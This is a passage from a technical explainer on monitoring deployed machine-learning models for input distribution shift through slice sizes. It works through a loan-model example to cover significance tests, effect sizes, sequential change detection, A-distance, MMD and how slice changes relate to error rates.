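taken over every slice in both datasets. If nothing has changed, χ² is about *K* − 1 on average for *K* slices, a number that statisticians call its degrees of freedom. A much larger value is evidence of a change. With only two slices, such as "no credit history" and everyone else, χ² is simply the square of *z*.

The single test is good at detecting small changes across many slices. Suppose the lender uses QuantTree to make 32 equal slices, each with 300 of 9,600 baseline applicants. In a batch of 1,920 applicants, it expects about 60 per slice but finds 72 in half of the slices and 48 in the other half. Testing each slice alone gives a p-value of about 0.15, so Holm's procedure would flag none of them. The single test gives a chi-squared statistic of 64 with 31 degrees of freedom, and a p-value of about 0.0004.

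The chi-squared test can miss a large change in one slice that Holm's method detects. Suppose one slice grows from 60 to 90 and the rest vary only by chance. The slice's p-value is about 0.0006, which is below Holm's first threshold of 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. The change adds only about 12 to χ², while chance variation in the other 31 slices typically adds about 30. With a total of 42, *p* is roughly 0.09, which is above 0.05.

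The chi-squared test needs slices that do not overlap, since it would otherwise count some people several times. It also relies on an approximation that is poor when expected counts are very low (a common rule of thumb is at least five per slice). With QuantTree's fixed shares, the distribution of χ² when nothing has changed depends only on those shares and the numbers of records, not on how incomes or ages are distributed. Instead of relying on the approximation, an operator can therefore simulate the correct threshold once, using random numbers, and apply it to any dataset with continuous features.

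### How large the change is

A p-value reflects both the size of a change and the amount of data, so with enough data almost any change is statistically significant. Suppose a card company compares a million old transactions with a million new ones and finds that a slice has grown from 5% to 5.12% of the total. The p-value is about 0.0001, which is significant even after correcting for testing 187 slices, but few people would care about the difference.

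An effect size measures the change itself. For two proportions, a common choice is Cohen's *h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

h = 2 arcsin √s₂ − 2 arcsin √s₁.

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference is easier to tell from chance. Going from 5% to 6.5% gives *h* ≈ 0.065, but going from 50% to 51.5% gives only 0.03. NCSS similarly points out that a fall from 0.400 to 0.399 hardly matters, while a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 halves the risk of a rare event.

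The measure also separates the two ingredients of the test, since

z ≈ h × √[N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂)].

For the slice with no credit history, this is 0.065 × 41, or about 2.6, close to the exact value of 2.75. For the card company, *h* is only 0.005, but the square root is 707.

Cohen suggested treating an *h* of 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These values are a poor fit for slices. If the lender's slice C grew from 10% to 15%, *h* would be only 0.15, below the value for a small effect, even though the model is wrong about 40% of the people in that slice. An operator would do better to decide how much growth in each slice is worth investigating, and raise an alarm only when a change is both statistically significant and at least that large.

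A footnote in the 2021 paper omits the factor of 2 from the formula for *h*. Anyone who copied it would get values half as large as Cohen's, so a change of 0.2 would come out as 0.1. The error does not affect the paper's results, because Ackerman and colleagues based their decisions on p-values and left effect sizes for future work. They also noted that effect sizes, unlike p-values, do not usually come with an adjustment for multiple tests.

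For a partition, the corresponding measure is Cohen's *w*:

w = √[sum of (s₂ − s₁)²/s₁],

with one term for each slice. Cohen's values for small, medium and large are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the example with 32 slices, every slice grew or shrank by a fifth, so *w* = 0.2.

A confidence interval is often easier to explain than either measure. For the slice with no credit history, the 95% interval for the growth runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The lender can see that the slice has probably grown, but that the data are consistent with anything from almost no growth to growth by half.

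### Separate data for the baseline sizes

These tests all assume that the operator chose the slices without looking at the records being counted. Ackerman and colleagues measured the baseline sizes in the same half of the data that FreaAI had searched, which can make slices appear to shrink after deployment.

Suppose there are 100 possible slices, each with a true size of 5%, and a search through 1,000 records keeps the slice with the most records. By chance, that slice will typically contain about 6.7% of them. In the next 1,000 records it will probably contain about 5%, so it will seem to have shrunk by a quarter though its true size has not changed.

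FreaAI's bias should be smaller because it does not choose slices by size alone, but a slice that happens to contain extra records is still more likely to meet the minimum size and pass the hypergeometric filter. The highest-density heuristic has the same problem, because a range fitted as tightly as possible around 90% of one sample will usually contain slightly less than 90% of the next. The resulting apparent shrinkage can cause false alarms in the two-sided test and hide real growth in the one-sided test by offsetting it.

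The remedy is to search for slices in one part of the baseline data and measure their sizes in another. Only the search needs labels, so the lender could measure the sizes using old applications whose outcomes it never learned. These should include rejected applications, because the deployment data will contain every applicant and not just the people who get loans.

### Monitoring over time

Operators usually run a test repeatedly. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Ben-David, Gehrke and Kifer, 2004) describes a widely used scheme for data that arrive continuously. A reference window holds a fixed set of early records, and a current window of the most recent records slides forward as new ones arrive. The algorithm compares the two windows after each new record. When it detects a change, it starts again with a new reference window.

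The reference window stays fixed so that slow changes can add up. If slice C grew by 0.1 percentage points a week, comparing each week with the one before probably wouldn't reveal the growth. After a year, though, C would be about 5 points larger than in the reference window.

A longer current window can detect smaller changes in slice size, but it takes longer to fill with records from after the change. If C jumps from 10% to 15% of applicants, then 500 applicants later a window of 2,000 will still contain 1,500 from before the jump, and C's expected share of it will be only 11.25%. Ben-David and colleagues therefore run several pairs of windows at once, with 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 records in their experiments.

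The trade-off also appears in current software. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes image classifiers trained on one collection of aerial photographs and drift detectors tested on batches of 16, 32 or 64 images from another collection. Detection generally improved with batch size, although one method did well even with 16 images. The detectors compared the networks' internal features instead of counting slices, but detection is still delayed while a batch fills.

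Repeated testing brings back the problem of false alarms. If the lender runs Holm's procedure every week with α = 0.05, it can expect up to 2.6 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, it could divide α by 52 as well as by 187, but the first threshold would then be about 0.000005. This approach cannot work if the test runs forever. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a fair coin will eventually produce every possible pattern of heads and tails, so a test that uses only a limited stretch of data at a time will eventually raise a false alarm.

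To limit false alarms, they simulate streams with no change, record the largest value the test statistic reaches in each, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the simulated streams exceed it. With thresholds based on streams of 20,000 records, their tests raised an average of 3.6 to 9.8 false alarms in 2 million records with no change, depending on the statistic. With streams of 50,000, the average fell to 0.6 to 1.8.

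One of their statistics divides the difference in a slice's share between two windows by √[s(1 − s)], where *s* is the average of the two shares. For windows of equal length, this is the z-test statistic without the factor for sample size. Dividing this way makes small slices easier to monitor. If a slice grows from nothing to a share η, the number of records needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/η. With the plain difference in shares, on which their A-distance is based, the number their guarantee requires grows as 1/η².

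### Tests that update with every record

Sequential tests update the evidence after each record, so they don't need fixed windows. Each record is either in the slice or not. Suppose slice C held 10% of the baseline applicants and the lender wants to know if it has grown to 15%. An applicant in C is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely under the new share as under the old one, and any other applicant is 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 times as likely. The product of these numbers over all applicants so far is the likelihood ratio, which *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) uses to test one proportion against another.

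The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It adds up the logarithms of these numbers, +0.405 for an applicant in C and −0.057 for anyone else, and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

Here gₜ is the total after applicant *t* and ℓₜ is that applicant's logarithm. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The total tends to fall back to zero while C's share is 10%, but rises by about 0.012 per applicant when the share is 15%.

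CUSUM controls the average time until a false alarm, as Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) describe in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings*. A threshold of 11.5 keeps this above 100,000 applicants, and the lender would detect the growth to 15% after roughly 900 applicants on average. To monitor 187 slices this way with the same overall rate of false alarms, it could raise each threshold by ln 187 ≈ 5.2, which would add about 430 applicants to the delay. Kurt and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time until a false alarm, but only if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change, and the lender has to guess the 15%. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* is one of several recent works on detecting changes across many streams of yes-or-no data.

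Some newer tests limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values cannot do this because an operator who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will have too many false alarms. The newer tests use an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, no matter when the operator stops. The likelihood ratio for slice C is an e-process because, while C holds 10% of applicants, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1.

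The operator raises the alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) sets out this rule in general form. The lender can check after every applicant for as long as it likes, and the chance of a false alarm will still be at most 5%. This is consistent with the argument about the coin, because an e-process takes account of the whole history.

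That memory slows detection when the change comes late. After 1,000 applicants with no change, the likelihood ratio will typically have shrunk by a factor of about 50,000, and new evidence must first make up for that. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) deals with this by combining e-processes that start at different times, giving less weight to later starts. For *K* streams, it raises the threshold to *K*/α, or 3,740 for 187 slices. The limit on false alarms holds even if the slices overlap, for much the same reason as Holm's does. The paper also covers an alternative that treats late and early changes equally, but its limit on false alarms loosens as monitoring goes on.

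The calculations for slice C treat the baseline share of 10% as exact, although the lender estimated it from 10,000 applicants. Comparing 10% with 15% leaves some room for error in that estimate, because the evidence grows on average only if C's true share is above about 12.4%. This threshold also acts as a minimum effect size, since smaller increases will rarely set off the alarm.

### Seasons and clusters

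Some changes are real but expected. If students apply for loans every September, a comparison with the whole of last year will raise an alarm every September. The lender could compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but if 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over the year, the baseline would shrink to about 833. The increase from 5% to 6.5% would then have a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant even as a single test. A single September also doesn't show how much Septembers normally vary. Weekly patterns are easier to handle, because the lender can use windows that cover whole weeks.

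The tests also assume that records are independent. When a large employer closes, hundreds of similar people may apply within days, and a broker may submit applications in a batch. Such clusters make slice sizes vary more than they would if records were independent, so the p-values are too low.

The lender can use past data to measure how serious this is. Chance alone should make the share of a 5% slice vary by about half a percentage point between batches of 2,000. If the share typically varied by a full point in earlier, uneventful months, a rise to 6.5% is only one and a half times the normal variation, and the lender should set its threshold using the one-point figure.

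## What slice sizes reveal about features and their combinations

A slice's true size depends only on the input distribution, p(x), so a change in size that isn't due to chance means that p(x) has changed. Unchanged sizes are much weaker evidence that p(x) has stayed the same, because it can change a lot without affecting the size of any slice the operator counts.

### The A-distance

In 2004, Ben-David and colleagues made this relationship precise with a measure called the A-distance. The "A" stands for a family of slices, such as all ranges of income. If P₁(S) and P₂(S) are the true sizes of a slice *S* before and after deployment, the A-distance is the largest change in size anywhere in the family:

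d(P₁, P₂) = largest value of |P₁(S) − P₂(S)| over all slices S in the family.

The paper multiplies this by 2, which doesn't affect the argument. If the lender counts only its three income slices, and their shares change from 70%, 20% and 10% to 63%, 22% and 15%, the A-distance is 0.07.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which monitoring software often uses for single numeric features, is a special case of the A-distance. Suppose the family contains the slice "income below $x" for every value of *x*. The size of each slice is then the cumulative distribution of income at *x*, and the A-distance is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative curves, which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Any change in the distribution of income changes the size of at least one of these slices, because the cumulative curve determines the whole distribution.

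At the other extreme, the family could contain every possible set of inputs. The A-distance is then the total variation distance. Searching fewer sets cannot find a larger difference, so the A-distance for any family is at most the total variation, which gives the lender a minimum for the overall change. Total variation is also the smallest share of the old applicants that someone would have to replace to get the new distribution. If slice C really has grown from 10% to 15%, that share is at least 5%.

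The lender has no such maximum. If its slices stay at 70%, 20% and 10%, the total variation could still be anything from 0 to 1, because everyone could have moved to a different income within their slice. The unchanged sizes only rule out changes in the share of people in each slice or in a combination of slices, such as everyone who earns over $30,000.

Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons not to use total variation. It responds to differences that nobody cares about, so two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 can have a total variation of 0.1. It can also be impossible to estimate. With *n* possible inputs, a test needs at least on the order of n^(2/3) records to reliably distinguish some pairs of distributions, even though they are far apart. For a continuous feature, *n* is infinite, so in the worst case no amount of data is enough. The operator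 therefore has to monitor a smaller family of slices and will miss any change that doesn't affect their sizes.

### Changes in pairs of features

Suppose half of the lender's applicants own a home and half have borrowed before. In the baseline data the two features are unrelated, but later homeowners are more likely than other applicants to have borrowed before.

| Applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
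| Own a home, have borrowed | 25% | 40% |
| Own a home, have not borrowed | 25% | 10% |
| Do not own a home, have borrowed | 25% | 10% |
| Do not own a home, have not borrowed | 25% | 40% |

Homeowners made up 50% of applicants both before (25% + 25%) and after (40% + 10%). The share who had borrowed also stayed at 50%. The A-distance over one-feature slices is therefore 0, and no amount of data would reveal the change through those slices.

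Every two-feature slice has grown or shrunk by 15 percentage points. In a batch of 2,000 applicants, with 10,000 in the baseline, that is about 14 standard errors, so the lender could hardly miss it. The total variation is larger, at 0.30. It equals the increase in the share of applicants who match the rule "owns a home and has borrowed, *or* neither", which rose from 50% to 80%. Slice searches usually join conditions with "and", so they would find the 15-point changes but not this 30-point one.

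Numeric features behave the same way. Dasu and colleagues generated records with two features whose averages and spreads stayed constant while the correlation between them rose by 0.08 every 50,000 records. They used a kdq-tree, which halves the range of each feature in turn, and its measure of change jumped slightly but visibly at each step. As they point out, a method that examines each feature separately could not detect such a change. Ackerman and colleagues created changes of this kind in the weak-slice experiments by permuting features.

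### Changes in three or more features

Counting all the two-feature slices does not solve the problem either. Suppose a third yes/no feature records whether the person applied online, and in the baseline data all three features are independent and true half the time. Each of the eight combinations then makes up 12.5% of applicants. Later, every applicant has either no yeses or two, and each of the four remaining combinations makes up 25%.

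In the baseline data, homeowners who had borrowed before made up 25% of the total, with 12.5% applying online and 12.5% not. Now none of them applied online, because that would be a third yes, but those who did not apply online have doubled to 25%, so the slice is the same size. The same happens in every other pair, so all the two-feature slices are still 25% and all the one-feature slices are still 50%. Yet half of the old combinations have disappeared. The group with an even number of yeses has gone from 50% to 100%, so the total variation is one half.

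The example works with any number of features. With *k* of them, no slice that uses fewer than *k* features changes size, and the total variation is still one half. Each slice that uses all *k* starts with a share of only 1/2^k and either doubles or disappears. For ten features, that share is about 0.1%, or two people in a batch of 2,000. FreaAI combines at most three features, so it would miss such a change in four. A list of itemsets with a minimum size of 5% would include combinations of four of these features, at 6.25% each, but not of five.

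Changes this neat are probably rare, but an ordinary software fault can have a similar effect. Suppose a card company operates in two countries, and customers in each make half of all payments. A tenth of payments cross the border, in equal numbers each way, and a yes/no feature marks them. Then a fault starts marking a random tenth of payments instead. The mark still appears on a tenth of all payments, a tenth of payments by each country's customers, and a tenth of payments to each country's shops. Every slice defined by one or two of the three features (customer country, shop country and mark) therefore stays the same size. But nine out of ten marked payments are now domestic, and the slice "customer in the first country, shop in the first country, marked as cross-border" has grown from zero to 4.5% of all payments.

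A partition can detect such changes if it happens to cut the right features. A kdq-tree that cut all three of the lender's yes/no features would have a slice for each of the eight combinations, so the change would be obvious. A tree that stopped before it reached these three features would miss it.

### The cost of finer slices

Slices that combine more features can reveal more kinds of change, but there are many more of them and each contains fewer records. The next table uses the 13 census features, each cut into five equal ranges. It assumes records are spread evenly, with 10,000 in the baseline and 2,000 in the new batch. The last column shows approximately how much a slice must grow for its growth to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all the slices in its row.

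| Features in each slice | Number of slices | Size of each | Expected records in batch | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 20% | 400 | 17% |
| 2 | 1,950 | 4% | 80 | 53% |
| 3 | 35,750 | 0.8% | 16 | 150% |

Changes are hard to detect largely because the slices are small. Even if the lender tested just one three-feature slice, with no correction for multiple tests, the slice would have to grow by about 56% for the test to detect the change.

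A Bonferroni correction does not work for an infinite family such as "all ranges of income", because the threshold would be zero. Ben-David and colleagues instead use a theory by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which counts the different groups of records that the slices can pick out. From three applicants with different incomes, a range can pick out seven of the eight possible groups, but not the poorest and the richest without the one in the middle. The *VC dimension* of a family is the size of the largest set of records from which its slices can pick out every possible group. It is 1 for slices such as "income below $x", 2 for ranges, and 26 for slices that can restrict each of 13 features to a range.

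If the VC dimension is *d*, the slices can divide *n* records in only about n^d ways, which for large *n* is far fewer than the 2^n possible groups. This leads to a guarantee for all the slices at once. With *m* records in each of two samples, the probability that the observed change in any slice is wrong by ε or more is less than

4 · (2m)^d · e^(−mε²/4).

To be 99% sure that no slice is wrong by five percentage points, the lender would need about 27,000 records in each sample for d = 1, 46,000 for d = 2 and 590,000 for d = 26. These numbers are far too conservative to use directly. For the slices "income below $x", about 2,100 records are enough to keep chance differences below five points 99% of the time, based on the known distribution of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The formula is more useful for showing that the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.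 Actual thresholds should come from simulation or from shuffling the records.

The A-distance also treats all changes of the same number of points alike. A fall from 50% to 40% counts the same as a fall from 10% to nothing, although chance is much less likely to produce the second. Ben-David and colleagues therefore proposed the *relativized discrepancy*:

φ = largest value of |P₁(S) − P₂(S)| / √min(s, 1 − s),

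where *s* is the average of the slice's two sizes. (The statistic in the previous section that divides by √[s(1 − s)] is a close variant.) The fall from 50% to 40% now scores 0.15, and the fall from 10% to nothing scores 0.45.

When a range of values grows from holding no records to holding a share η of them, φ = √(2η). Ben-David and colleagues calculate that windows of 30/η records are then enough to be 99% sure of a real change, which means 300 records if η is 10% and 3,000 if it is 1%. These figures are slightly low, because their theorem limits the chance of a false alarm to (2n)^d · e^(−nφ²/4), which with d = 2 requires about 355 and 4,600 records. Those are still far fewer than the corresponding guarantee for the plain A-distance requires, which is about 10,300 and 1.4 million.

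Most of the 355 records are needed because the search covers every range. If the operator had chosen one range in advance, seven records in it would be enough, provided that all seven were in the second window. With no real change, each record would be equally likely to fall in either window, so the probability that all seven fall in the second is 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. With η at 10%, a window of 70 records would contain seven in that range on average.

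Ben-David and colleagues compared the statistics on simulated streams of two million numbers, each with 99 changes. In one stream, the numbers were spread evenly between −p and p, and each change slightly widened or narrowed the range. With the stricter of two sets of thresholds, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reported 25 changes on time using one-sided slices and 52 using all ranges. The relativized discrepancy reported 86 using only one-sided slices. The relativized discrepancy had no such advantage when the changes affected the middle of the distribution. On streams of binomial counts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reported only 20 changes on time, and the relativized discrepancy only 11.

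### Experiments with partitions

The 2004 experiments all used a single feature, and the paper left open how to choose slices for several features. Researchers tested partitions as a solution between 2006 and 2020.

Dasu and colleagues used streams of five million records, with a change every 50,000 records and windows of 10,000. They compared the old slice sizes, *p*, with the new ones, *q*, using the Kullback-Leibler distance, which is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all slices. They added half a record to every count to avoid dividing by zero. The program reported a change only when the distance stayed above its threshold for 500 records in a row.

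When only the correlation between two features changed, by a random amount between 0.05 and 0.1 each time, the kdq-tree detected 43 of the 99 changes on time and another 18 late. With changes of 0.1 to 0.2, it detected 97 on time and one late. The researchers then added features whose distributions never changed.

| Features | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
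| 4 | 89 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 84 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 83 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 65 | 12 | 22 | 6 |

The decline makes sense because slicing on an unchanged feature leaves fewer records in each slice without separating the affected records from the rest. Ten features is also few for a loan model.

Boracchi and colleagues tested QuantTree in 2018 on simulated data with 2, 8, 32 and 64 features. They used 32 or 128 slices, each holding an equal share of the baseline data. The smaller experiments had 4,096 baseline records and batches of 64. They gave every change the same overall magnitude to isolate the effect of the number of features. The share of changes detected (the power of the test) still fell clearly as features were added. QuantTree did better than two other partitions, one built around random centres and one that followed the density of the data. It also did better on four real datasets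 with artificial shifts added, including one of credit card transactions with 29 features.

All the tree-based methods in that study first rotated the data with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them. This improved detection but makes slices harder to interpret in monitoring, because each slice is defined by limits on mixtures of income, age and every other feature instead of a rule such as "income below $52,000".

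*Nonparametric and Online Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams using QuantTree* (Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, 2022) adapts the method to check for changes after every record while controlling the average time until a false alarm.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues compared their equal-intensity k-means clusters with ordinary k-means, the kdq-tree and QuantTree, using chi-squared statistics for all four. The simulated tests had two features, 2,000 baseline records and batches of 200. The real data came from five sources, including particle physics, spoken Arabic digits and flying insects, with 2,000 or 3,000 baseline records and batches of 500 to 1,000. The table gives averages.

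| Partition | Missed (simulated) | False alarms (simulated) | Missed (real) | False alarms (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-intensity k-means | 58.5% | 4.3% | 32.6% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary k-means | 66.0% | 3.4% | 33.7% | 2.4% |
| kdq-tree | 59.4% | 4.4% | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| QuantTree | 70.8% | 4.4% | 57.2% | 4.8% |

On the real data, equal-intensity k-means led ordinary k-means by only about one percentage point and raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so it is not much of an improvement. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. On the insect data, equal-intensity k-means missed 12% of the changes and QuantTree missed 77%. On one particle dataset with 50 features, both detected every change. On another particle dataset, with four features, all four methods missed between 74% and 93%.

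The simulated test closest to the homeowner example raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2. The paper's settings also include a small shift in one average. Equal-intensity k-means missed 81% of these changes, and QuantTree missed 91%. Two-feature slices can reveal a change in correlation, but a batch of 200 records is usually too small to show one this weak.

QuantTree came first in 2018 and last in 2020, but the two studies tested it on different kinds of data. Boracchi and colleagues moved and rotated whole distributions, whereas many of Liu and colleagues' datasets consisted of separate clusters, which QuantTree's cuts can split. Each team tested its own method on data it had chosen. Neither result shows which partition would suit a particular lender, though both studies suggest that the choice makes a big difference.

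### Tests of the whole distribution

All these experiments used slices fixed before the new data arrived, but the new data can also help choose the slices. In *Tree Models for Difference and Change Detection in a Complex Environment*, Wang, Ziedins and colleagues (2012) built a decision tree from two datasets at once, choosing each question to bring out differences between them. They applied this method to fires in and around Blenheim, a New Zealand town where an arsonist had been active from October 2006 to January 2007. One group of similar fires in the tree had 22 ordinary fires and no suspicious ones in 2004–2005, but 43 ordinary and 41 suspicious ones in 2006–2007.

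A standard test gives this group a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low because the tree searched for the group where the two periods differed most. A classifier two-sample test avoids this problem by dividing the data. The operator mixes baseline and deployment records, trains a classifier on half of them to predict which dataset each came from, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the classifier does significantly better than chance, the distributions differ.

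Training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart is closely related to counting slices. The inputs that the classifier assigns to the deployment data form a slice, and the classifier can beat chance only if that slice has grown. With equal numbers of records from each dataset, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, which is 65% for the homeowner example and 75% for the three-feature example. A real classifier may not find the best rule. In the three-feature example, neither the first split nor the second helps separate the datasets, so a decision tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the right ones.

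Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) involves no slices at all. It uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two records, and compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = (average within baseline) + (average within deployment) − 2 × (average between the two).

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on monitoring in online retail, notes that MMD with a suitable kernel responds to any difference in the joint distribution. In the three-feature example, let the similarity be 1 for identical applicants, and halve it for each feature on which they differ. Two random baseline applicants then have an average similarity of 0.75³ ≈ 0.422, and so do a baseline applicant and a new one. Among new applicants, a quarter of pairs are identical and the rest differ on exactly two features, so the average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.438. MMD² is 0.016,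 which is small but not zero, even though no one- or two-feature slice has changed.

With ten features instead of three, the same calculation gives about 0.000001. MMD can in principle detect a change in any combination, but this kernel gives little weight to combinations of many features. Other kernels would weight them differently, so choosing a kernel is much like choosing which slices to count.

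Recent comparisons generally favour MMD. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) compared many tests on simulated datasets, including some in which each feature's own distribution stayed the same. With two features, MMD detected 90% of the changes on average. Two chi-squared tests that count records in bins, the nearest equivalent to monitoring a partition, detected 79% and 75%. A multivariate version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected 54%. With five features, MMD again detected the most changes, at 82%. The study gives no five-feature results for the binned tests, probably because a grid in five dimensions has too many cells.

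Classifiers tend to do less well, partly because they use half of the data for training. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes them as often weaker than tests based on MMD. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) reports that they trailed MMD tests that adapt their kernel to the data on Blob, a standard benchmark of small clusters that differ subtly in shape. A new method based on generative processes beat both, detecting 93% of differences with 270 records from each distribution. But with 90 records, every test detected less than 21%, so even an advanced method needs enough data.

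Many real shifts are visible in single features, so an operator does not always need a multivariate test. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) compared Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature with classifiers trained on examples of drift. When the feature averages had shifted, the classifiers did not do significantly better than the tests. In Almansour and Tonguz's study of aerial photographs, the method that worked well with only 16 images was the Cramér-von Mises test, which their software applies to one feature at a time.

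Some comparisons could not have shown the advantage of monitoring combinations of features. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tests five detectors, including MMD and a classifier, on census records, but the only change it introduces is to make people 5 to 20 years older, which would be visible in a chart of ages.

Slices have an advantage over MMD because they can show which records changed, while MMD produces only a single number. If "homeowners who have borrowed before" has grown from 25% to 40%, the lender knows where to look. The two kinds of method can also work together, with one detecting a change and the other locating it. Dasu and colleagues demonstrated how to locate a change using two sets of 10,000 points, where they had removed about half of the points inside a circle in the second set. After the change was detected, their program compared each box of the kdq-tree with everything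 outside it, and a map of the scores clearly showed the hole. But the program could score only the boxes in its tree, so a changed region that crosses several boxes will show up in pieces.

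## What slice sizes reveal about the error rate

The lender can know exactly where the inputs have changed without knowing whether its model now makes more mistakes. If it measured each slice's error rate in the baseline data, it can use slice sizes to answer part of that question.

### Splitting a change in the error rate

For a partition, the overall error rate is the sum of each slice's size times its error rate. Let *s* and *e* be a slice's size and error rate in the baseline data, and *s*′ and *e*′ the same quantities in deployment. The change in the overall error rate is then

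sum of (s′ − s) · e + sum of s′ · (e′ − e).

The sum on the left, the *size part*, is what the change would be if every slice kept its baseline error rate. The sum on the right, the *within-slice part*, comes from changes in the slices' error rates. The lender can calculate the size part from old labels and new slice sizes. Slice-size monitoring measures only this part, because the within-slice part includes *e*′, which requires labels from deployment to measure.

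The next table applies this to the loan model under two possible changes in the mix of applicants. In both cases, each slice keeps its baseline error rate.

| Slice | Error rate | Baseline size | More low earners | More middle earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above $60,000) | 5% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| B ($30,000 to $60,000) | 10% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| C (below $30,000) | 40% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
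| Overall error rate | | 9.5% | 13% | 9.5% |

When low earners increase, slice A shrinks by 10 points, which removes 0.5 points of error, and slice C grows by 10 points, which adds 4 points, so the error rate rises by 3.5 points. With 10,000 baseline applicants and 2,000 new ones, the 95% margin of error on that rise is about 0.7 points. The lender would therefore have good evidence of a substantial rise, provided the error rates within the slices have not changed.

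Social scientists have long used the same arithmetic. A town with many retired people has a higher death rate than a young town, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives the general formula, known as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

The split depends on which period's values are held fixed. Suppose low earners increase as in the table and the error rate in C also rises from 40% to 50%. The overall error rate then rises by 5.5 points to 15%. The formula above attributes 3.5 points to sizes and 2 to errors within slices. If the lender instead weighted the changes in size by the new error rates, the split would be 4.5 and 1. According to *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), such a choice can even reverse a study's conclusions. Without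 new labels, the lender knows only the old error rates, so it has to use those.

The size part also differs from the full effect of input shift, because a change in the mix of people inside C can raise C's error rate, and that rise counts towards the within-slice part along with any concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula that captures all of the input shift, because it has an expected error for each individual input instead of each slice. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows that the same kind of split works for any way of grouping the data.

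Cai and colleagues also deal with inputs that appear in only one dataset. If a group is missing from the baseline data, it has no baseline error rate, and the size part is undefined. Their method compares the two periods' error rates only on inputs that are reasonably common in both, and reports separately how much of the change comes from other inputs. In one of their examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their full analysis needs some labels from Maryland, so it can explain a fall in accuracy after the fact but cannot replace missing labels.

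### Large changes that do no harm

In the table's last column, A has shrunk by 30 points and B has grown by 35, yet the error rate is still 9.5%. B's growth adds 3.5 points of error, while A's shrinkage removes 1.5 points and C's removes 2.

Every test from the earlier sections would rank this harmless change above the harmful one. In a batch of 2,000, B grows by about 33 standard errors here, while C grows by about 13 in the harmful case. Cohen's *w* is 0.88 for the harmless change, well above Cohen's threshold for a large effect, and 0.34 for the harmful one. A significant change in slice sizes therefore does not prove harm, and a larger change is not necessarily more harmful.

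Slice sizes add up to 100%, so some slices can grow only if others shrink. The size part is therefore also equal to

sum of (s′ − s) · (e − E),

where *E* is the overall baseline error rate. The quantity e − E is the slice's divergence, which is 30.5 points for C, 0.5 for B and −4.5 for A. Growth in B hardly matters in itself because the model's error rate there is close to average. An operator with baseline labels can use this formula to turn a list of size changes into a single estimate of their effect on the error rate, instead of treating every significant change as equally worrying.

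Counting only weak slices avoids some false alarms. C shrinks in the harmless case, so a one-sided test for growth in C would not raise an alarm. But the size of C alone is not a reliable guide to the error rate either. If the sizes became 88%, 0% and 12%, the error rate would fall to 9.2% even though C had grown. The error rate would rise to 10.5% with sizes of 50%, 40% and 10%, which leave C unchanged.

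Harmless shifts may be common. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) created 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets. They removed most or all of one kind of record from the training data, such as 80% of the records above the median on some feature, and gradually put those records back after a simulated deployment. Even a test that used the true errors found a rise in the average error in only 1,218 of the shifts (17%), although such shifts ought to hurt a model. The test required strong evidence, so it probably missed some small rises, but an alarm for every shift would still have been wrong much of the time.

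### Overlapping slices

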